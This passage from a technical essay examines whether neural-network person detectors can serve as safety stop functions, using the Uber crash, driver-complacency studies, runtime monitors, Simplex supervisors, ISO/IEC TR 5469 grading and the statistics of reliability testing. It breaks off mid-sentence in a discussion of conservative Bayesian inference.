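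By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed its software to apply. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, called "action suppression", during which the car did not brake for the hazard. The pause gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real, and the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. At 0.2 seconds before the impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

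Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision, because the software also limited how suddenly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked at once within that limit, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 miles per hour. Full braking when the software predicted the collision might just have avoided her. She was then about 22 metres away, and the car needed about 21 metres to stop at the deceleration that police found possible on that road.

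The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software drove. This was not because of false alarms, but because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which commands to follow if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. The factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Still, Uber had removed an independent safeguard without fully replacing its functions.

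After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the pause and then removed it, let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's system switched on. The company reported no increase in false emergency braking. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with up to 45 before, so this does not show that the software could have operated without the pause at the earlier speeds.

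### Do people take less care?

Uber's design depended on an attentive operator. Video showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. NTSB concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor oversight and neglect of "automation complacency" contributed. The term describes how people monitor a machine less carefully as they get used to it working. She had already completed that route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, after a tablet made it easier to log events. This allowed it to run more cars, but left no second person to watch the road.

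Field studies of ordinary drivers show the same tendency. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, lent 29 people a Volvo for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist function keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road. By the second half of the month, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than without any automation. The odds rose during the month in two of the three groups. The third group, recruited from people who drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) by IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute. The groups were small and used different software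 versions, which makes it hard to tell why they differed.

Reminders to pay attention help only partly. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which then checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while warnings that escalated became 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, but they also looked away from the road more often around the reminders than before.

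Other evidence suggests less over-reliance. AAA Western and Central New York's *Trust but Verify* describes a six-to-eight-week study in which drivers at first paid more attention with assistance than without it, and relaxed only after some weeks. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, questionnaire respondents said they monitored their cars most of the time and seldom texted or watched videos. But *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* reports that over-reliance and complacency were common in interviews with 60 Australian drivers. Drivers' own accounts of their attention are weaker evidence than video of where they look.

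Pilot Assist and Autopilot drive continuously, whereas most safety functions act only when a demand occurs. *Adaptive automation*, a controlled experiment, tested something closer to the second case. Participants did a side task while driving, in one condition with an automatic backup available. With the backup, they looked away from the road more, and their median score on the side task was 9.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 when they drove manually, a small but statistically significant difference.

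Driver warning systems have mixed effects. McCombs School of Business' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* describes Agarwal, Yang and Konana's analysis of sensor data from 195,743 cars sold in 2018 and 2019. According to National Collision Repairer, cars with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings had 5.7% more hard braking and 5.3% more speeding than cars without assistance, while cars with blind-spot detection had 6.8% less hard braking and 9.3% less speeding. The extra hard braking could be drivers responding to the warnings, so the increase in speeding is a better sign of reduced care. The study controlled for drivers' demographics and the cars' other features, but buyers who choose warning systems may still differ from those who don't.

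People near a machine may also rely on its safety functions. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020) reports simulator experiments in which drivers whose own car had no assistance protected themselves less at intersections if they believed that an approaching car would brake by itself. A warehouse worker who steps out in front of a forklift because it has a camera would be making the same mistake, with less physical protection than a driver has.

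Whether reliance cancels a safeguard's benefit depends on how many overlooked hazards the safeguard catches. If a braking system catches 80% of the hazards a driver overlooks, the driver would have to overlook more than five times as many to be worse off than without the system. If a camera catches only 20%, an increase of more than a quarter is enough. Speeding is a poor measure of overlooked hazards, but a 5% change in speeding is far smaller than either increase. Reduced attention probably removes part of the benefit of a good emergency brake and could remove all the benefit of a weak warning camera.

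Evidence of this kind is thinner for industrial vehicles. The Quebec study of construction machines, for example, did not measure whether operators looked around less. People who rely too much on a safety function might also remove another safeguard. That is a larger step than paying less attention, and rules can prevent it. Altendorf's saw must keep its blade guard even if its owner trusts the cameras.

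### What a learned component makes worse

Much of this would happen even without AI. When danger is rare, any detector that sometimes errs will produce mostly false stops, whether it is a smoke alarm or a pressure switch. The surveyed workers were bypassing conventional guards, and a simple timer could have imposed Uber's one-second pause.

Unnecessary stops from a learned component are harder to explain than those from a light curtain. When a light curtain trips for no apparent reason, a technician can look for dust on a lens, a bent post or a loose cable, and repairing the fault ends the false stops. When a neural network mistakes a fire hydrant for a person, every part may be working. Workers cannot easily tell which objects to keep out of its view, and the manufacturer may have to retrain the network, which can have side effects on other detections. Operators who cannot predict stops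 cannot plan work around them, which gives them a stronger reason to switch the system off.

One advantage of a camera system is that it can save the picture that led to each stop. If the software marked a coat on a hook as a person, a supervisor can see this and move the coat. But the picture doesn't explain why the network mistook that coat for a person and ignored the one beside it.

Over-reliance is also harder to correct. People get little warning that a network is about to fail, since it may recognise a thousand workers standing up and then miss one who is kneeling. The NTSB cites research showing that the less often an automated system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. This is also true of interlocks, but a fail-safe interlock still protects an inattentive operator from most of its own faults.

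Finally, a manufacturer can change the threshold of a learned component with a software update, and nearly all the complaints it receives will be about unnecessary stops. At the middle setting in the invented example, customers experience a thousand unnecessary stops for every missed demand, and most missed demands may cause no injury or even go unnoticed. A manufacturer that tunes its product by customer feedback will therefore tend to raise the threshold, and it cannot learn from complaints how many more people the new version misses.

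## Can the system detect that its learned part has failed?

A light curtain stops the machine if its cable is cut, but a neural network that misses a person still classifies the scene as clear. A camera-based stop function is fail-safe against such a miss only if another part of the system can detect that the classification is doubtful and stop the machine.

A runtime monitor can detect some failures of the learned part. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes monitors that examine a network's input, its internal values or its output. When a monitor finds a problem, it switches control to a back-up without AI, which may be a simpler controller or a switch that cuts the power. Every kind of monitor misses some faults, so developers need to know which faults a monitor should detect and how those faults show up during operation.

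### Watchdogs and test targets

A watchdog on the computer that runs the network detects crashes and broken connections. It also detects a frozen picture if each of the computer's regular "heartbeat" messages carries a number that advances only when a new camera frame arrives. The watchdog does not check whether the network's results are correct.

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) demonstrated this limit in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, which tested a small plug-in processor for neural networks. They fired electromagnetic pulses at it to imitate disturbances from radiation or an unstable power supply. Depending on the network, 19% to 40% of pulses aimed at a sensitive spot during operation made the device hang or report an error, which a watchdog would detect. Another 19% to 31% left the device responding as usual but with accuracy below 5% until somebody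 reloaded the network. In 12 of 22 such cases recorded in detail, the device gave every picture the same label. A person detector with a similar fault might report an empty scene in every frame.

These percentages do not predict how often the fault occurs in service, because the pulses targeted weak spots on a single device. The Bureau of Indian Standards cites research that found deep networks fairly insensitive to random hardware errors. But the pulses also corrupted networks that were already loaded and idle, so a check at start-up is not enough. Kučerák and colleagues recommend giving the network a stored reference picture at regular intervals and comparing its answer with the correct one. If the answers differ, the system reloads the network, which restored accuracy in every case they observed. Slight corruption may leave the answer to one picture unchanged, so several reference pictures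 work better. This check cannot reveal a gap in the training, because an undamaged network has the same gap.

A stored picture also bypasses the camera, but a physical target in the camera's view tests everything from the lens to the final output. In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016) placed a white board with a black cross in front of a stereo camera for farm robots. The software reported a fault unless it found more than 900 measured points where the board stood. The test worked well in general but did not detect a partly covered lens, presumably because enough of the board remained visible.

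Some conventional safety cameras avoid this weakness by using the entire background as the target. IEC TS 61496-4-2, a technical specification from 2022, covers cameras that watch a fixed pattern, such as a black and white checkerboard, and stop the machine when an object hides part of it. As with a light curtain, the machine can run only while a signal arrives from every part of the monitored area. If dirt completely blocks the camera's view, the machine must stop within the normal response time. If dirt or ageing parts weaken detection, it must stop within five seconds, in which a walking person covers 8 metres.

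The specification does not cover classifying complex objects, so a camera of this kind stops for a pallet as well as for a person.

### Checking the picture

An image-quality monitor measures simple properties of the picture, such as brightness, contrast or sharpness, and raises an alarm when one leaves its normal range. Ingibergsson and colleagues required the picture to use at least a tenth of the available brightness levels. This rule detected a fully covered lens, which produces an almost uniformly dark picture, but it too missed the partly covered lens.

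A newer monitor for surveillance cameras shows how narrow such checks can be. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor designed for two faults: a lens blocked so that the picture loses its texture, and an abrupt change in brightness. It detected 67% of these faults and under 2% of others. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of video, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours.

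Good image quality does not guarantee good detection. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) points out that a small blemish can hide a pedestrian while hardly changing the statistics of the whole image. A network may also still detect everyone in an image that is poor throughout. A monitor that stops the machine whenever the overall image quality is poor will therefore cause some unnecessary stops and miss some dangerous blemishes.

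Developers can also train a network to recognise camera faults. *VALISENS* (2025) describes one for automated vehicles that distinguishes between bad weather, defects in the image sensor, and a lens blocked by dirt, ice or fogging. Identifying the fault is useful because the remedies differ. A vehicle can signal that its lens needs cleaning, but in fog it has to slow down or use other sensors. However, this network is also a learned component, so it may fail to recognise a kind of dirt that its training pictures did not include.

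### Unusual pictures and wrong answers

A sharp, well-lit picture can still show something that was not in the training data, such as a new type of protective suit. Researchers call such input "out of distribution". Monitors for this input compare each picture, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is large.

A monitor that detects unusual input does not reliably detect wrong output. It may raise an unnecessary alarm when the network correctly recognises a person in a suit that never appeared in its training data, and raise no alarm when the network misses a person in ordinary clothes on an ordinary day. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. In their experiments, ranking monitors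 by their ability to spot unusual input did not identify the best detector of errors.

The runway study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, contains examples of both mistakes. One of its monitors measures an image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and variety of detail, and rejects images whose values were rare in training. When the researchers added slight noise to the test images, the monitor rejected nearly all of them, although the network would have handled 68% correctly. With a medium frosted-glass effect, the network made errors in 39% of the images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors.

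Uncertainty estimates use the network's output to detect possible failure. The simplest is the confidence score. Others measure how much the answers differ between several separately trained networks, or between several runs of one network with random parts switched off. A wrong answer can still have a high confidence score, and when the network misses a person, it may draw no box around them, which leaves no score to check.

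In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to detect when a network using lidar data had missed a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian on the road ahead. A monitor that treated low confidence scores as a sign of a miss did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that this is because the network tends to miss objects in crowded scenes, where it also finds many others and the highest score among them is usually high.

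### How much current monitors catch

Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor, TRIM, is a small neural network that reads summaries of the lidar detector's internal values over four successive frames. They trained it on recordings in which people had labelled the objects, so it could learn which internal patterns accompany a missed object. In 918 of the 6,019 test frames, the detector had missed at least one object within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

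In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for person detection in ordinary photographs. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same picture from DINO, a large general-purpose image network. During training, it learned to make the two agree when the detector had found everybody and disagree when the detector had missed someone. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results from a smaller test of a monitor in driving scenarios.

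| Study | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, three monitors together | 48% of images with an error | 39% of correct images |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | 90% of frames with a miss | 64% of good frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, stricter threshold | 95% of frames with a miss | 76% of good frames |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | People missed in accepted pictures fall from 36% to 16% | 5% of good pictures |
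| *Taming Silent Failures* | 29 of 31 failures | 0 of 100 normal scenarios |

The rows are not directly comparable. For example, the runway study counts a slightly misplaced box as an error, while Zimmermann and colleagues measure the errors that remain in the pictures their monitor accepts. But some differences are too large to ignore. At 90% detection, the lidar monitor raises about four false alarms for every justified one. The frames are half a second apart, so a car that braked at every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose the monitor as one low-compute signal among several, which might help decide when a vehicle should slow down.

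The result from *Taming Silent Failures* is much better but rests on few cases. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. There were no false alarms in 100 scenarios, but by the paper's calculation the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, which could still mean several unnecessary stops a day on a busy machine.

The monitor for person detection gives the best result on a realistic number of pictures, so its performance under new conditions matters most. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it, without adjusting the threshold, on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. Averaged over these six groups, the detector missed 71% of people on its own and 66% in the pictures that the monitor accepted. In bad weather, the group most relevant to a machine, the share of people missed fell from 34% to 29%. The paper's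 conclusion gives 85% detection for both familiar and new kinds of picture, but its results table supports that figure only for the familiar ones.

The same experiment tested three established methods for detecting unusual input. On familiar photographs, they reduced the share of missed people by only about one percentage point, as one would expect if most misses occur in ordinary pictures.

### When the monitor misses the same people

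Suppose the invented camera from earlier misses 1 demand in 100, or 10,000 per million, and a monitor catches 90% of those misses in time to stop the machine. That leaves 1,000 missed demands per million. The developers measured the 90% on cases the camera had missed, so the calculation does not assume that the camera and monitor fail independently. It does assume that future misses will resemble the ones in the test.

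The monitor's average catch rate may hide large differences between types of miss. Suppose that 9,000 of the detector's misses come from glare, dirt or poor light, and 1,000 involve people it does not recognise even in a good picture. The monitor catches 99% of the misses in poor pictures but only 9% of those in good ones, because its developers trained it on much the same photographs as the detector. It still catches 90% overall. Then the plant issues new overalls, and the misses in good pictures rise from 1,000 to 5,000.

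| Situation | Missed by the camera | Caught by the monitor | Left per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 |
| After the new overalls | 14,000 | 9,360 (67%) | 4,640 |
| Monitor fails whenever the camera does | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The new overalls increase the camera's misses by 40%, but they more than quadruple the number that the monitor also misses. In the last row, the monitor provides no protection, although it may work well on pictures that the camera handles correctly.

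The runway study found something close to the last row. A monitor that checked the network's internal values caught 20% of errors on the normal test images. With strong noise, the network made errors in 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The researchers attribute this to the monitor being closely tied to the network, so that whatever disturbs one also disturbs the other. The simpler monitor, which checked brightness and similar properties, rejected all the noisy images. Several simple checks that use different information can therefore be more valuable than one sophisticated check on the network's internal values.

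Even in the first row, the camera and monitor together miss far more demands than the light curtain in the earlier invented example, which misses 100 per million. To match it, the monitor would have to catch 99% of the camera's misses. When Yatbaz and colleagues set their lidar monitors to catch 99% of bad frames, every version also rejected more than 90% of good ones.

### Supervisors that do not trust the network

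A system that stops whenever a second sensor disagrees with the camera can catch errors that leave no trace in the picture, unless both sensors miss the same person. Two processors running identical copies of a network are enough to reveal hardware corruption of the kind Kučerák and colleagues produced. Detecting a gap in the network's training requires a different network or, better, a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

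Control engineers have developed a more general arrangement called Simplex, a form of runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, while a simple safe controller stands by. A monitor continuously decides whether the high-performance controller may continue or the safe one must take over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation.

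The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still bring the machine back. Engineers therefore calculate in advance the region of states, such as combinations of position and speed, from which the safe controller is certain to recover. If the region is small, the monitor intervenes often, even when the network is doing well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarged the region for a mobile robot by choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, even with a learned controller in charge. At the opposite extreme, the Bureau of Indian Standards describes limits so tight that the AI merely copies the limiter's behaviour and brings no benefit.

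Simple sensors can measure a robot's position and speed, but detecting whether a person is in its path requires perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states the difficulty formally. A controller that is provably safe with perfect perception has no safety guarantee once a neural network supplies its observations. Always braking would be a trivial solution, so the paper also requires the correction to interfere as little as possible.

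Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design for cars that gives the supervisor its own perception. A conventional algorithm, without learning, searches lidar data for obstacles of any kind. Its developers could prove that it detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed, the supervisor stops the car.

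The guarantee implies a speed limit. With the invented values k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect a standing adult 1.7 metres tall up to 80 metres away, but is certain to detect a person lying on the road, 0.25 metres high, only within 7.5 metres. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time for the standing adult from about 100 km/h. For the person lying down, the limit is 25 km/h, so even a fully verified supervisor may protect some people only at low speed.

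Stopping the car at every disagreement is also disruptive. In the new version, the supervisor reports to the learned system which limit its plan violated and requests another. If the new plan passes the same check, the supervisor accepts it; otherwise, it stops the car. The proof of safety assumes that the check never approves an unsafe plan. It also assumes that the car starts in a state from which a safe action is always available, so it does not cover a car that is already driving too fast for the obstacle ahead.

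In an industrial cell, a light curtain or laser scanner can play the supervisor's part, although it will stop the robot for pallets too.

### Who monitors the monitor?

Like the detector, a monitor that is a neural network can have gaps in its training, so it seems to need its own monitor, which would need another, and so on. The Bureau of Indian Standards accepts learned monitors but expects developers to justify how independent the monitor is of the main system. Independence addresses failures the two would share, but the monitor can still fail on its own.

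Defenders of learned monitors reply that the monitor's task can be simpler than the detector's. This is convincing for a dirty lens, because a few lines of ordinary code can recognise an almost black picture and engineers can test that code thoroughly. It is less convincing for missed people, because the monitor must pick up some sign that a person is there or that the scene is difficult, which may be as hard as detecting the person. The monitor built by Zimmermann and colleagues needs a second large image network for this, which they note adds considerable computing time.

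Another reply is that a monitor need not be accurate if it is cautious, since its false alarms only stop the machine. Zimmermann and colleagues want a monitor to warn by default when its input makes no sense. Their design reduces each of the two descriptions of a picture to 64 numbers and accepts the picture only if their similarity is at least 0.843 out of a maximum of 1. Two random lists of 64 numbers nearly always have a similarity between −0.4 and 0.4, so nonsense should trigger a warning. That reasoning holds for random numbers, but unfamiliar pictures do not produce them. In the tests on cartoons and other new styles, the monitor still accepted pictures in which the detector had missed most of the people.

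More cautious monitoring also makes a machine less usable, as the lidar results show. A monitor that always gives a warning would be safe, but the machine could never run. The regress of monitors checking other monitors can end in two ways. The final check can rely on a part simple enough for engineers to verify, such as a reference pattern, a laser scanner or a rule that cuts the power. Or developers can stop adding monitors, test the detector and monitor as one unit, and show that the remaining rate of missed demands is acceptable. The second way requires much more test data, because the combined unit should fail less often than the detector alone.

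### Freezing the model and controlling updates

All these measurements apply to one version of the network. If it keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested, and the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that this undermines the verification. The straightforward solution is to freeze the network before the final tests and run it unchanged. This includes checking the stored network regularly, because a hardware fault can corrupt it and so change it without approval.

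A frozen network cannot adapt to new overalls or a new camera, so the manufacturer will eventually want to change something. Retraining can change which people the function misses, and so can a new threshold, a different lens or a version of the network compressed for a smaller processor. The specification for conventional safety cameras forbids any adjustment of detection capability without a key, a password or a tool. The same rule would suit a learned component, because a remote software update could otherwise change the detection capability of thousands of machines overnight.

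Comparing average results is not enough to approve a new version. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 recorded entries and the new one misses 80. If the old network detected 30 of those 80, the developers need to know what the 30 have in common. They might all be people kneeling to service the machine, in which case the update would improve the average but remove protection from those workers.

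After the detector is retrained, the monitor needs new tests as well. TRIM and the monitor for person detection were both trained on the internal values of a particular detector with fixed parameters. The same values may mean something different in the retrained detector, so a monitor that caught 90% of the old version's misses may catch far fewer of the new one's. The developers then have to retrain the monitor, reset its threshold and test the pair again. A light curtain that supervises the camera needs no such adjustment, although the updated camera may change which demands reach it.

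Simplex was originally a way to try out new controllers on critical systems, with the safe controller ready to take over. A manufacturer can be even more cautious by first running the new network alongside the old one, without connecting the new network's output to the machine, and recording both outputs. People can then examine the cases where the two disagree before the new network takes control.

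The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends using incidents and, where conditions allow, recorded field data to extend the tests. Complaints mostly concern unnecessary stops, but a second sensor can help find cases where the camera missed a person. If a light curtain stops the robot while the camera system classifies the scene as clear, the system can save the images for somebody to check whether they show a person or a pallet. A machine whose only safeguard is the camera produces no such record, so its manufacturer must rely on tests done elsewhere or on reports of accidents and near misses.

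## Can a learned stop function be shown to be reliable enough?

For a light curtain, an assessor adds up the failure rates of the parts and checks the logic against its specification. This does not work for a learned person detector, which can miss somebody even when every part works and has no complete specification. A manufacturer can instead offer a record of how the developers built and checked the network, which new AI standards describe, and a count of how often the function misses people in realistic tests.

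### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades an AI component by usage level, which describes what the AI does, and by technology class. The usage levels in the table follow the text printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, but the robot-cell examples are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make automated decisions | A network decides whether a person is in the cell |
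| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, makes no such decisions | A network helps to diagnose a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates part of the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool proposes test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A camera slows the robot before people reach the light curtain |
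| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

The technology class describes how well engineers can manage the AI's risk. In Class I, they can develop and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. A single product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a network can belong to Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The class makes no difference at level D, which is also the only level where the AI may keep learning during operation.

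A network that decides when to stop a robot belongs to level A1, so it is acceptable only if it is not in Class III. To check this, developers apply the report's three-stage realization principle, which divides an AI system into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing new inputs to produce an output. For each stage, they list the properties they want, find methods that can achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. They must then argue that meeting all the criteria makes the overall risk acceptable.

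For a camera that stops a robot, the acquisition stage might require pictures that stay usable in the darkest permitted lighting. The training stage might require enough correctly labelled pictures of people kneeling, and the output stage might require limits on delay and on how often the system misses a person entering. The hazard analysis lists the dangerous situations. The test data must include each one, cover its reasonable variations and contain enough different examples. The network's output must also stay stable when the input varies slightly.

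One worked example in the report uses a similar camera. A mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and a network turns its camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software checks the map and triggers a protective stop if something is too close. The report places the network at level A1 and in Class II. Its performance criteria include indicators for single pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, and independently reviewed results, but no numerical limits. Class II therefore means that suitable methods exist, but it doesn't show that the robot has reached a particular SIL. The example is also easier than person detection, because distances can be checked with a tape measure.

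### The standards still in preparation

The report was a response to a gap in IEC 61508. In 2022, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* noted that the standard contained no usable information on AI and that its revision would not add any. A technical report can only inform, so ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a project that began in February 2025. Developers are to use Part 1 together with the existing functional-safety standards, so the SIL scale will remain. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on the committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

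There is less guidance specific to machinery than the standards catalogues suggest. The document DIN published in July 2025 is the German edition of TR 5469 and adds no rules for machines. ISO has a report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, but it leaves out safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, according to the AI Standards Hub summary (2021). A builder who wants a camera to stop a robot therefore has to work from the general report, TR 5469.

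Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" of the AI (ISO, 2024). The last category includes functional insufficiencies such as a missed pedestrian. In March 2026, ISO dropped a proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. ISO now plans to put general requirements in a full International Standard, and the entry for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* lists a registration date of 7 October 2026. Registration is an early stage, and the drafts are still to come.

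### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a function misses a share p of demands and that the demands are independent. The chance that it handles n demands in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a run of n successes supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true share is below p. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 3 / p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule works for failures per hour.

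| Claim at 95% confidence | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| At most 1 missed demand in 100 | 300 demands |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 demands |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands |
| At most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| At most 10⁻⁶ per hour (limit of SIL 2) | 3 million hours, or 342 years |
| At most 10⁻⁷ per hour (limit of SIL 3) | 30 million hours, or 3,420 years |

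Each miss makes the test longer. The developers need about 4,700 demands to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after one miss, and about 6,300 after two. They cannot repair the network after a miss and continue the count, because the earlier successes came from a different network.

To have a good chance of passing, the function must also be considerably more reliable than claimed. A function that misses an average of 1 demand in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

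A thousand robots running day and night together collect 3 million hours in about four months, so the SIL 2 limit looks attainable. But those hours count only if all the robots run the same version of the network in comparable conditions and somebody notices every miss. Noticing every miss is hard where the camera is the only safeguard.

### What counts as one demand

A frozen network gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, so it may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains where the randomness comes from. The network is wrong about a fixed set of inputs, and its failure probability is the total probability that one of them occurs:

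P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

The randomness is in the situations that people and machines create, so a test has to sample situations. Video frames are poor evidence because many of them show the same situation. If a person takes four seconds to cross the monitored zone, a camera at 25 frames per second records 100 frames of the same person in the same clothes and light. Thirty such entries produce 3,000 frames. Counting frames would suggest a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but thirty entries are only enough to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10.

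Entries by the same worker can also be correlated. Suppose that 30 workers each walk into a cell 100 times. If the network performs poorly on one worker's build or clothing, it will do so on many of that worker's entries. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 entries provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. Recruiting more people, in more plants, therefore helps more than repeating entries with the same people.

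The formula for the failure probability also shows why test conditions must match use. If a network misses 1 standing person in 10,000 and 1 kneeling person in 100, it will miss about 1 person in 5,000 in a test where 1% of the people kneel. In a maintenance area where 10% kneel, the same network will miss about 1 in 920, because the probabilities of the inputs have changed.

Developers can test kneeling and standing people separately and then weight the results for each site. The Bureau of Indian Standards likewise suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. Weighting works only for situations that somebody thought to include, so it cannot correct for a missing kind of clothing.

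After a model update, the network may get different inputs wrong, so strictly the count starts again at zero. A detector has an advantage over a mechanical device here, because its developers can replay thousands of recorded entries through the new version overnight. But each time they use the results to choose between versions or adjust a threshold, they fit the network a little more closely to those recordings. After enough rounds, a perfect score may show only that the network suits them. Testing on recordings that the developers never see avoids this, as long as somebody keeps replacing the ones that have been used.

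### The limits of testing and the use of prior evidence

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case against proving very high reliability by testing. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that must fail no more than once in 10 million to 1 billion hours. Testing it for long enough to show this is impractical. Combining several less reliable programs doesn't help, because calculating their combined reliability depends on the programs failing independently, and confirming that would take just as much testing.

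Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is about one half. A year without failure is therefore weak support for a claim about the program's reliability over the next thousand years.

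Both papers concern targets far beyond those of most stop functions. Testing can readily demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 demands, as well as the lower SILs when a large fleet supplies the hours. The argument applies fully from about SIL 3 upwards. It also applies to ordinary software, which doesn't undergo 3,420 years of testing either. Functional-safety standards accept such software because its developers followed a strict process and can trace each requirement to the code. A defender of learned components could fairly ask for the same treatment, but much of this process relies on a written specification, which a network lacks.

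Assessors usually know something before testing, such as how an earlier version performed or how carefully the team worked. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with test results, but an optimistic starting assumption may then determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), limits this danger. The assessor commits to a modest prior claim, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with it.

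For example, an assessor may be confident to a degree θ that the function misses at most a share ε of demands. After n demands without a miss, the confidence that it misses at most a larger share p is at least

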